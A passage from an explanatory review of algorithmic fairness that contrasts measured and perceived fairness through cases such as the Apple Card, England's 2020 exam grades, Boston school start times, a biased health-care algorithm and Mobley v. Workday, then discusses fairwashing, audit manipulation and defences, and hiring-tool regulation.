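Some researchers use people's feedback to choose or refine a fairness criterion, rather than to check a system against one that someone else chose. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023) collected judgments from 58 members of the public on the fairness of loan predictions, fed them into models, and measured the effect on a large set of individual and group fairness metrics. The metrics matter because a model that follows people's feedback could become less fair by other standards.

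Another approach starts from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues turned this principle into a formal criterion in 2012. To apply it, the bank needs to know how similar any two applicants are for the purpose of getting a loan. Olson, Deng and colleagues learn this from experts' answers to questions such as "Is applicant *i* more similar to *j* or to *k*?" (*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, 2026). People usually find such comparisons easier than rating similarity with a number.

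The method assumes that there is a true distance *d* between any two applicants, and that experts make more mistakes when the two distances are close:

Pr(expert says *k* is closer) = exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

If the squared distances are 2 to *j* and 1 to *k*, an expert picks *k* 73% of the time. An algorithm uses many such answers to estimate how much each feature should count toward the distance. Olson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate approaches the true distance as the number of people in the data grows.

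The outcome favorability bias has no obvious way to affect the experts' answers, because they aren't asked whether a decision was fair and have no application of their own. It could return if the bank asked its applicants instead, since rejected applicants have a reason to see themselves as similar to people who got loans. The proof also assumes that experts' mistakes are random. If most experts wrongly considered an applicant's neighborhood relevant, the algorithm would reproduce that prejudice.

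The answers may also depend on whom the researcher asks. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) asked people whether an automated moderator should treat two online comments alike, and studied how their judgments varied with characteristics such as race, age, education and political views. It cautions against assuming that everyone would give similar feedback.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) calculates how much a system's scores must change when it adopts a new community's standard. A panel decides which pairs of people count as similar and how far apart their scores may be. Suppose two applicants score 0 and 0.4, and a new panel allows a gap of only 0.1. The smallest correction moves each score by 0.15, raising the first to 0.15 and lowering the second to 0.25.

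Uncertainty about which fairness standard applies can make the correction to scores much larger. For example, five applicants might have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with similar applicants allowed to differ by at most 0.05. If the panel says that the first and second applicants are similar, and the third and fourth, no score has to move by more than 0.1. The same is true if it pairs the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth. But if the bank doesn't know which standard applies and tries to satisfy both, each applicant must be within 0.05 of the next. The first and last can then be at most 0.2 apart, so each has to move by 0.4 if they share the change equally. Asking the panel a few more questions could avoid most of that change.

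The choice of pairs can also leave differences in treatment between groups unchecked. Shah points out that if panels compare people only within their own community, a system can satisfy every panel by giving everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1. A bank could then approve everyone in group A and reject everyone in group B without violating either group's standard.

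## Deployed systems whose measured and perceived fairness diverged

Deployed systems do not assign approvals and rejections at random, so researchers cannot calculate how much of a public outcry comes from outcome favorability. Records of disputes still offer some evidence. Favorability may explain a lot if only people who lost out objected, but it explains less if people who gained also objected or if the objectors pointed to a fault that someone could check.

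### The Apple Card

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided on applications and set credit limits. On November 7, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share ownership of what they earn. He called it sex discrimination. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* quotes Wozniak as also complaining that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction".

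Both men received a better outcome than their wives, yet they objected to the card. If people simply approved of systems that favored them, the two men should have defended it. They may have felt that their household lost out, or been angry on their wives' behalf, but favorability explains these reactions only if a spouse's outcome counts as one's own.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of unlawful disparate impact (unequal outcomes for a protected group under a neutral policy). It also had the bank explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department of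 discrimination, and every explanation relied on lawful factors such as income, debt and missed payments.

This finding is narrower than it may sound. The department did not publish its equation, but a simple regression of this kind would be

limit = a + b × (woman) + c × (accounts in her or his own name)

and the auditor would check whether b is zero. Suppose each account adds $2,000 to the limit, and husbands have five accounts on average while wives have three. The wives' limits would be $4,000 lower on average, and b would still be zero. The department found differences like this among the couples who complained. In some of them, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. The report acknowledges that even lawful credit scoring can perpetuate the effects of past discrimination. It gives neither overall approval rates for women and men nor repayment data, so readers can't check demographic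 parity or equalized odds.

The couples used a different standard, that people who share their finances should get the same terms. The department called the belief that spouses are entitled to the same terms a common misconception. That settles the legal question, but a wife who has helped manage a mortgage for ten years may be as reliable a borrower as the husband whose name is on it. The card also did not allow authorized users, so a spouse could not share her partner's account and had to apply on her own record.

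The objectors were largely right about the procedure. The law required the bank to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit, and Hansson said that a customer service agent could not explain why his limit and his wife's differed. Cardholders had to wait six months to appeal their limit. The department criticized the lack of transparency and the wait. Within days of the complaints, Goldman Sachs reviewed the two wives' files again, raised their limits to match their husbands', and abolished the waiting period. This quick response shows that the bank could have offered earlier appeals from the start, but it does not show that sex had influenced the original limits.

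Outcome favorability probably contributed to the complaints that reached the department. Almost all of the complainants came forward because their earlier experience with credit had led them to expect approval or better terms, much like the experimental participants who thought they had earned an award but did not receive it. But the department interviewed only people who had complained, so it could not compare their views with those of applicants who got the limit they wanted.

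### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, still had to arrange grades for GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and for A levels, which most university applicants take at about 18. According to the *Executive summary* of Ofqual's interim report, each grade was supposed to be the one the student would most likely have achieved in the exam.

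Teachers submitted a grade for every student and ranked the students within each grade. Exam boards then standardized the grades with a statistical model. In its main form, the model predicted how many students at a school would get each grade in a subject, based largely on the school's results in earlier years. It then assigned those grades to students in rank order.

In 2020, Ofqual's standardization model lowered around 40% of teachers' A-level grades. After an outcry, the government replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* reports that Ofqual's interim report, published on results day, showed that standardization reduced the share of grades at C or above more for pupils from low socio-economic backgrounds than for others. Ofqual then said that the share of A* and A grades had fallen less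 for poorer pupils. Both statements can be true, so whether the model seemed to harm poorer pupils depended on which grade boundary was used. A larger drop for poorer pupils would not prove that the model was biased, because teachers may have overestimated some groups more than others.

Ofqual's later analysis found no evidence that poorer pupils had been disadvantaged. Education Business' *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* reports that the analysis also found that male students' previous advantage at A level, after accounting for other variables, continued to narrow in the teachers' grades, the calculated grades and the final grades. The gender comparison is therefore no reason to prefer one set of grades over another.

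You can't tell from these group averages whether a particular student got the right grade. Suppose 10% of a school's students usually get an A in history. This year the class has 20 students, and five of them would have got an A in the exam. The model predicts two As, so the students ranked third, fourth and fifth get a B. If it makes the opposite mistake at a similar school, the average for poorer students could still be exactly right. A student who complained that the model had graded her on her school's past results would be correct, even if the equality analysis was accurate too.

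Small classes presented another problem. A week before A-level results came out, Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) explained that statistical models are unreliable for very small numbers. Where a school had entered few students in a subject, Ofqual would rely much more on the teachers' grades. The statistical reason is sound. If a quarter of a school's students typically get an A, the standard error of the share in a class of n students is

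√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

This is about 22 percentage points for a class of four and 4 points for a year group of 100. But teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's, so the exception gave students in small classes an advantage. If teachers everywhere proposed twice as many As as the model predicted, a large class would lose half of its As, while a class of four would keep them all. Two students with identical work could get different grades because their classes were different sizes.

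The exception tended to help private schools, where small classes are more common. An analysis by sex or family background would detect this only indirectly, because it doesn't compare students by class size. Ofqual's full interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, covers the technical treatment of small classes in a separate section.

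The return to teachers' grades helped students whose grades the model had lowered, but not students whose teachers had graded strictly. Those students now had to compete for university places with more people who had high grades. Nobody could check whether the model's grade or the teacher's was more accurate for an individual student, because there were no exam results to compare them with.

Outcome favorability seems to have played a part. Before results day, Ofqual had described how it would treat small classes, but the outcry that forced the reversal came after students had seen their grades. Students could also compare their results with the specific, better grades their teachers had given them. But people often notice what is wrong with a rule only when they see it applied. The government replaced the disputed procedure and the unwelcome grades at the same time, so reactions to the reversal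 can't show which mattered more.

### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston Public Schools held a competition for computer scientists to redesign its bus system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the team's method took 50 buses off the road that fall without lengthening the average ride. The district then used the team's model to choose start times for all 125 of its schools.

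The existing start times were hard to defend. Under a 1990 policy, the district assigned schools to start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 and promised to rotate the times every five years, but it never did. Over 74% of high school students started before 8:00, which is bad for teenagers' sleep and health. Elementary schools started later in wealthier neighborhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Economically disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

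After consulting the community, the district chose four main objectives. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary students to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings on buses to reinvest in classrooms. The model represents such goals as costs and looks for the start times that minimize

total cost = Σ c(S, t) + Σ c(S, t, S′, t′)

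The first sum covers how undesirable time t is for school S, and the second covers pairs of schools, such as whether one bus could serve both. The chosen schedule would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6% and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would also have freed as much as $18 million. The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the policy behind the schedule in December 2017.

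Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reports that Boston Public Schools' new schedule would have changed start times at 105 schools. Most of the backlash came from parents of elementary school children. According to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*, many families faced a start two hours earlier and worried about their jobs and the cost of after-school care. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected that the changes would disproportionately harm families of color. On December 22, Superintendent Tommy Chang abandoned the new times for the next school year. In a statement reproduced in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he said the new times disrupted family schedules more than the district had intended.

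The pattern of protest fits outcome favorability, since the main objectors were the families who stood to lose. The district had already been using the team's bus routes, so using an algorithm was not new. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) notes that officials had expected some backlash because their survey had found parents with opposing preferences within every school. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Any schedule the district could afford would have disappointed many people.

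The parents had also found a real gap in the objectives. None of the four counted how far a school's start time moved. A family whose child had to start two hours earlier could look like a success if the child no longer finished after 4:00. The model could have included the size of the change, for example with a cost of

c(S, t) = λ × (number of students) × |t − current start time|

where a larger λ keeps schools closer to their existing times. Bertsimas and colleagues accept that the families' concerns were legitimate and say that the district can add them to the model as objectives. In contrast, The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) puts the emphasis on politics. A formula can include a cost for disruption, but someone still has to decide how many minutes of a teenager's sleep are worth an hour of after-school care.

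The designers' main results for the new times cover sleep, late finishes and money. They don't compare the new times by income or race, so they neither confirm nor refute the NAACP's objection, and the record doesn't show that selfish parents defeated a demonstrably fair schedule. Keeping the old schedule wasn't neutral either, because its disadvantages for poorer students were well documented. The district probably also heard less from some of the people who might have gained from the change. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates in its survey, and if the same families were also less likely to protest, they were underrepresented in both the survey and the protests.

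### A health-care algorithm that few patients knew about

Many health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

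The researchers tested whether patients with the same risk score R had the same average outcome Y, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score had similar care costs in the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the algorithm failed badly when the same comparison was made for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm did not use race, but its developers had trained it to predict costs. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, so accurate predictions of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

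An auditor applying one criterion to this algorithm would reach opposite conclusions depending on the outcome chosen, and would have passed the algorithm after checking only costs. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, the two sides applied different criteria to the same outcome.

The harm was large. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' decisions did little to correct the bias, as a comparison of actual enrollment with simulated alternatives shows:

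| How the program selects patients | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Doctors' and administrators' actual decisions | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar risk scores | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar risk scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted costs overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could be due to chance. A doctor seeing one patient at a time would have had trouble noticing the pattern, which appears only when someone compares thousands of patients with the same score.

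Healthier white patients gained places in the program and sicker Black patients missed out, but Obermeyer and colleagues did not ask either group what they thought. They note that the health sector already uses algorithms on a large scale "unbeknownst to many". Unlike someone applying for a credit card, a patient with a score at the 90th percentile had not applied for anything, and if her doctor did not enroll her, she may never have learned that the program existed.

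The algorithm was unfair by a measure that matters for patients' health, but nothing shows that patients perceived it as fair, so this case is not quite the reverse of the Apple Card. People who don't know about a decision can't be pleased or disappointed by it, so outcome favorability doesn't explain their silence or any approval. A hospital that monitored fairness by counting complaints would have missed the bias. The researchers found it because they had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records, data that outsiders rarely get.

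### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants who suspect a hiring algorithm have the opposite problem, because they know the outcome but not whether the algorithm caused it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that some rejections arrived within hours, which the plaintiffs see as a sign that no person had reviewed the application. They also allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old biases. Workday denies this. The judge has rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact to proceed.

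Workday says that its tools evaluate only qualifications and that it rigorously tests them to ensure they do not harm protected groups. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes this statement but also cites Stanford University research showing that a hiring tool can pass an aggregate audit and still systematically screen people out. For example, suppose a tool passes 60% of white and 30% of Black applicants at one employer, and 30% of white and 60% of Black applicants at another. If each group is split evenly between the two employers, the tool passes 45% of each group overall. An audit of the pooled data would find no disparity, even though Black applicants at the first employer pass at half the rate of white applicants.

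The plaintiffs have had difficulty getting the data to test the age claim. According to Workday's filings, the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data they obtained does not include it. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data because it belongs to the employers. The court also distinguishes between screening by Workday's own AI and screening on criteria an employer chose. Either could produce a rejection within hours. An employer might, for instance, automatically reject everyone without a particular license.

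A long run of rejections is also hard to interpret. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about 0.04%. With a 2% chance each time, it would be about 13%. Mobley's record is therefore suspicious only if his applications were competitive, and his record alone isn't enough to tell whether bias or strong competition was responsible.

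Outcome favorability could well affect who joins the lawsuit, since people who got the job have little reason to. Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, some applicants may be blaming software that never scored them. But Workday's comparison doesn't account for how often each result occurred. Declarations would describe rejection whether an employer rejected 80% of older applicants or 95%.

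The applicants claim that Workday's software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability, a possible defect that a comparison by race, sex or age could miss. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin declined to dismiss that claim. She also ruled that Workday must face claims under California law, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports.

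No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group. Workday argued that there is no evidence the AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the group's members. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

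## Designing systems that are fair and are judged fair

In the dispute over Workday's system, the company cites its own tests and the applicants cite their rejections. An employer that wants to avoid this kind of dispute could make its hiring system satisfy a measured fairness criterion or try to raise the fairness ratings that applicants give. It could also try to make those ratings follow measured fairness, so that people approve of the system when it is fair and object when it isn't.

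### Three possible goals

Outsiders can check a measured criterion, because two auditors with the same data will calculate the same error rates. A friendlier rejection letter won't change those rates. But the employer still has to choose between conflicting criteria, and none of them covers whether anyone explained the decision or listened to a complaint.

People value being heard for its own sake, which is one reason to aim for perceived fairness. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how New Jersey introduced quick arbitration hearings for car accident claims in the 1980s to relieve its courts. The courts got busier, because many people who would have settled privately now wanted a hearing. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases. Both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money.

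Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a system is fair only if auditors can formally verify its fairness at every stage and the people it decides about also judge it fair. Requiring both would stop a company from using good survey results to excuse biased decisions, or a good audit to excuse bad treatment. But the standard for perceived fairness needs to account for outcomes. An employer who hires 5% of applicants disappoints the other 95%, so a minimum average rating would favor employers who hire a larger share of applicants, whether or not they are fairer. Comparing ratings of two procedures that hire the same share would make more sense.

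Lindermayr and colleagues also want people to form "informed, well-calibrated" judgments, which is close to making ratings follow measured fairness. On Mechanical Turk, failing lowered ratings far more than visible bias did. A designer with this goal would try to shrink the first effect and increase the second. To test whether an explanation helps with the second, researchers could randomly show it to some people who rate a fair system and some who rate a biased one:

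gain in tracking = (effect on ratings of the fair system) − (effect on ratings of the biased system)

An explanation that raises the ratings of a fair system and a biased one by half a point each makes people more satisfied but no better at telling the systems apart. If an explanation instead raises the fair system's rating by 0.2 points and lowers the biased system's by 0.4, the gap between them grows by 0.6 points, even though the average rating falls. The Mechanical Turk experiment is weak evidence that explanations can widen this gap, since publishing details of the algorithm seemed to increase the rating penalty for bias.

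If an applicant understands equalized odds but thinks it is the wrong standard, her low fairness rating reflects a disagreement rather than a mistake. Trying to bring perceived fairness in line with measured fairness therefore makes most sense for matters of fact, such as whether the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

### Reconciling people to bad outcomes

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". The wish to be heard helps people accept a fair loss, but an authority can also use it to talk them into an unfair one. In one case he describes, a lawyer warned that his client might refuse a settlement because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and listened to her story. She then agreed to the settlement the lawyers had already worked out. The sociologist Erving Goffman compared this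 kind of treatment to the way con artists console a victim so that he goes home quietly.

Letting people comment on a decision can make the procedure seem fairer to them, even when they have been told that the decision is final. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set a workload for three groups of students. The first group had no say. The second commented on a tentative schedule, which the experimenter then changed to suit them better. The third heard that the schedule was final, gave their opinions anyway, and then heard the same schedule again. The second group gave the highest fairness ratings, perhaps partly because the change favored them. But the third group also rated the procedure as fairer than the first group did, and felt more in control. An appeal form might similarly make an employer's decisions seem fairer, even if nobody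 reads the appeals.

Researchers are uncomfortable saying that satisfied people are deceived, because this implies that researchers know better than those people what is fair. MacCoun suggests checking instead whether people's beliefs about a procedure match how it works. Rejected applicants who think that appeals often succeed, when none ever has, are wrong by their own standards.

### Explaining a biased model

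Companies can also produce misleading explanations automatically. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use the title word for creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They trained one complex model to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and another to predict from Florida records whether an offender will reoffend within two years. Their program, LaundryML, then searched for short lists of if-then rules that could pass as explanations of these models. It looked for lists that minimize

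(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups' rates of favorable predictions, so zero means demographic parity. A larger β produces fairer-looking rules that match the model less well. The researchers kept only lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, and chose the one that agreed with the model most often:

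| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups in the model's decisions | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gap between groups under the explanation | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Decisions on which the explanation and model agree | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance of sex or race in the model | 2nd | 5th |
| Importance of sex or race in the explanation | Last | 13th |

An explanation that matches 90.8% of a model's decisions can still hide more than half of the gap between two groups. Among 1,000 people split equally between the groups, the explanation disagrees with the model about 92, and changing 36 decisions is enough to cut a gap of 13 percentage points to 5.8. The explanation for reoffending is less convincing because it gets a quarter of the decisions wrong, which an auditor with the data could notice.

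An individual is much less likely to notice. LaundryML also searched for a separate explanation for each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and for whom the most similar people in the data showed a clear gap between the sexes. For every woman, it found rules that correctly predicted her rejection and showed no gap among the people similar to her. She would see only her own decision, which fits the rules. Aïvodji and colleagues did not show the rules to anyone, so the study proves that such explanations exist but not that people believe them.

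### Detecting false explanations and staged audits

Companies can also fool the software that auditors use to explain models. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP alter a person's data slightly and measure how the model's output changes. Many of the altered records don't resemble any real person, so a company can build a model that decides by race for real people but by a harmless feature when a record looks artificial. The tools then report the harmless feature as the important one.

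Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a check called AXE that uses only real records. It takes the feature that an explanation names as most important, finds the people who are most similar on that feature, and predicts the model's decision about one person from its decisions about the others. With one model trained on the COMPAS data, these predictions were 99% accurate for race, which the model used, and 74% accurate for a decoy feature. AXE scored the true explanation above the decoys in all ten tests, while two older measures failed to do so in three and seven tests, respectively. But the models in these tests based their decisions on race or sex alone. The use of race would probably be harder to detect in a model that gives it a small weight among 30 other features.

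For rule lists like LaundryML's, an auditor can compare how well the explanation matches the model in each group. A large difference can be a sign of fairwashing, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), but some difference is inevitable whenever an explanation is imperfect, and no method can rule out fairwashing completely. A company can also mislead with true statements. If an applicant would have passed with either another year of experience or an address in another neighborhood, the company can mention only the experience.

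Auditing the decisions themselves avoids the problem of false explanations, but a company may treat an auditor's test cases differently from real applications. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, half from each of two groups, changing two answers hides one percentage point of disparity. They cite a similar maneuver in advertising. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, run the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

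Under the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, the company has to answer a much larger set of cases. The auditor reads a random selection of the answers, using a cryptographic method that hides from the company which ones were read. The auditor also already knows how the model treats a few of the cases, so changing the answer to one of these exposes the company. Because the company doesn't know which cases count, it has to change more answers to be confident of passing. In simulations with real datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the manipulation. But the chance stayed very low when one group made up only 8% of the cases, because a company can hide a gap that affects a small group by changing only a few answers. The improvement may also be smaller in practice, since the researchers calculated how many changes a company would need to pass reliably, and a company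 willing to take more risk could make fewer.

These methods assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the company and uses each auditor's past reports to check new ones. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation is still an open problem.

### Why perceptions still matter

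People's opinions still matter despite the danger of manipulation. The research organization RAND points out that institutions in a democratic society need some public acceptance to use algorithms successfully. In Boston, protests stopped the school district from using its new start times and revealed a harm that the objectives had left out. Adding that harm to the model might have raised perceived fairness by improving the schedule, rather than by consoling people about an unchanged one.

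Acceptance can also depend more on the procedure than on the result. In arbitration cases from nine US states that MacCoun reviews, accepting an award was more closely associated with how fair people found the procedure (standardized coefficient 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). This supports the practical argument for perceived fairness, but it also shows how much a manipulative company could gain by making its procedures seem fair.

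Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, studied legitimacy, which is broader than fairness and concerns whether people see a decision as proper by shared norms. In nine surveys, participants judged short descriptions of companies' algorithmic decisions that varied in importance, data, safeguards and outcome. Notices and impact statements, which seem meant to reassure people, generally did not make decisions seem more legitimate. Good outcomes did, and an appeal process helped after bad ones. But most of these gains disappeared when the algorithm used race or something arbitrary, such as the day of the week.

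People are therefore harder to placate than MacCoun's examples might suggest, at least when they know what information a system uses. The descriptions in Martin and Waldman's surveys gave participants this information, whereas fairwashing hides it. The decisions in the surveys were also hypothetical. Martin and Waldman conclude that companies should prioritize testing for dubious inputs over writing better notices. That is sensible, but the health-care algorithm showed that removing race from the inputs doesn't guarantee fair results.

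### Bias audits and rights to an explanation

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that applicants must receive a notice about the tool, what it assesses and how to request an alternative process or accommodation, and that the audit reports adverse impact ratios. A group's ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender.

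The ratio is a version of demographic parity, so it can't show whether equally qualified people have the same chance. Suppose a warehouse company receives 500 applications from each of two groups and considers two versions of a tool that chooses people to interview. The versions differ only in how they treat group B:

| | Group A | Group B, version 1 | Group B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 150 | 150 |
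| Qualified applicants selected | 160 (80%) | 120 (80%) | 90 (60%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 30 (10%) | 35 (10%) | 65 (19%) |
| All applicants selected | 190 (38%) | 155 (31%) | 155 (31%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The published figures would be identical, although version 2 rejects twice as many qualified people in group B as version 1 does. The law also requires employers only to publish the ratio, not to reach a particular value.

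Few employers seem to publish even that. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, and the 116 they found covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that applicants often don't know that AI screened them, so they have little reason to complain. The city has since committed to most of the recommended improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.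 Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

European Union law puts more weight on the procedure, with rights to human intervention and to contest fully automated decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues warned in 2019 that the rules did not specify what counts as a valid explanation, which left a loophole for fairwashing. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in February 2025, when it ruled in a case about an Austrian credit-scoring company that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A fairwashed explanation would fail this standard, but the applicant would first have to discover that it was false. The court also suggested that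 it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, but a company can choose which differences to mention.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for such systems.

A designer who wants a system to be both fair and judged fair has to combine audits with explanations. New York's audit rule doesn't require employers to explain rejections, and an employer could explain every rejection, as the EU rights require, without anyone calculating how often the tool rejects qualified people in each group.

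### A design sequence for one hiring tool

The warehouse company could begin by choosing a criterion together with past applicants and current staff. An experiment by Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) shows that this choice affects how serious a disparity looks. Participants took the role of an employment agency that used predictions to allocate job coaching. The same decisions were five percentage points less accurate for Black job seekers than for white job seekers. Among those whom coaching would help to find a job, the share selected was nine points lower for Black job seekers, and among all job seekers it was 21 points lower.

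Participants who received guidance on what each group stood to gain, and on who deserved coaching, chose different metrics from those who received none. Discussion can therefore change which metric people choose, but this doesn't show that the new choice is better, and whoever writes the guidance gains influence over the result. It is also unclear whether rejected applicants would think better of a criterion because people like them helped choose it. For hiring, Kandul and colleagues cite a study by Sengewald and colleagues in which people judged it fairer to equalize the chances of qualified candidates than to equalize overall selection rates. If the company's panel agreed, the company would need to measure equalized odds as well as the ratio that New York requires.

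To do that, the company has to find out how many qualified people the tool rejects. It could interview a random sample of rejected applicants. If it interviewed 100 of the 345 rejected in group B, it should find about nine qualified people under version 1 and about 17 under version 2, enough to raise suspicion about version 2. An outside auditor could also use hidden test cases and check for inputs that people consider improper. The evidence for hidden test cases comes from mathematical proofs and simulations, not from audits of companies that were trying to cheat.

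Before people apply, the company should tell them about the tool and how to request an alternative, because applicants can't use an alternative or contest an automated decision they don't know about. Martin and Waldman's results suggest that this notice won't make the decisions seem more legitimate.

A rejected applicant should learn how the company applied its rule to her case, for example that the job requires a forklift license and her application didn't list one. In experiments, people rated other people's rejections as fairer when they came with this kind of reason, but there is much less evidence on how people rate their own. The company should also check that the tool actually used the stated reason. Before adopting a standard letter, it could test the letter with both versions of the tool to measure the gain in tracking. If the letter raised ratings of version 2 as much as those of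 version 1, it would hide the difference between them.

A rejected applicant who has a license should be able to send it to an employee with the power to reverse the decision. Appeals are among the better-supported ways to improve people's reactions to bad outcomes, although not every design has worked. But the students who commented on a schedule that was already final also gave higher ratings, so higher ratings can't show that an appeal process corrects mistakes. The company should count the mistaken rejections it corrects and keep reviewing a random sample of the rejections that nobody appeals. If the appeals and the sample both keep turning up licensed drivers whom the tool missed because they uploaded a photo of the license, the company should fix the tool and reconsider everyone it rejected for that reason, whether or not they complained.
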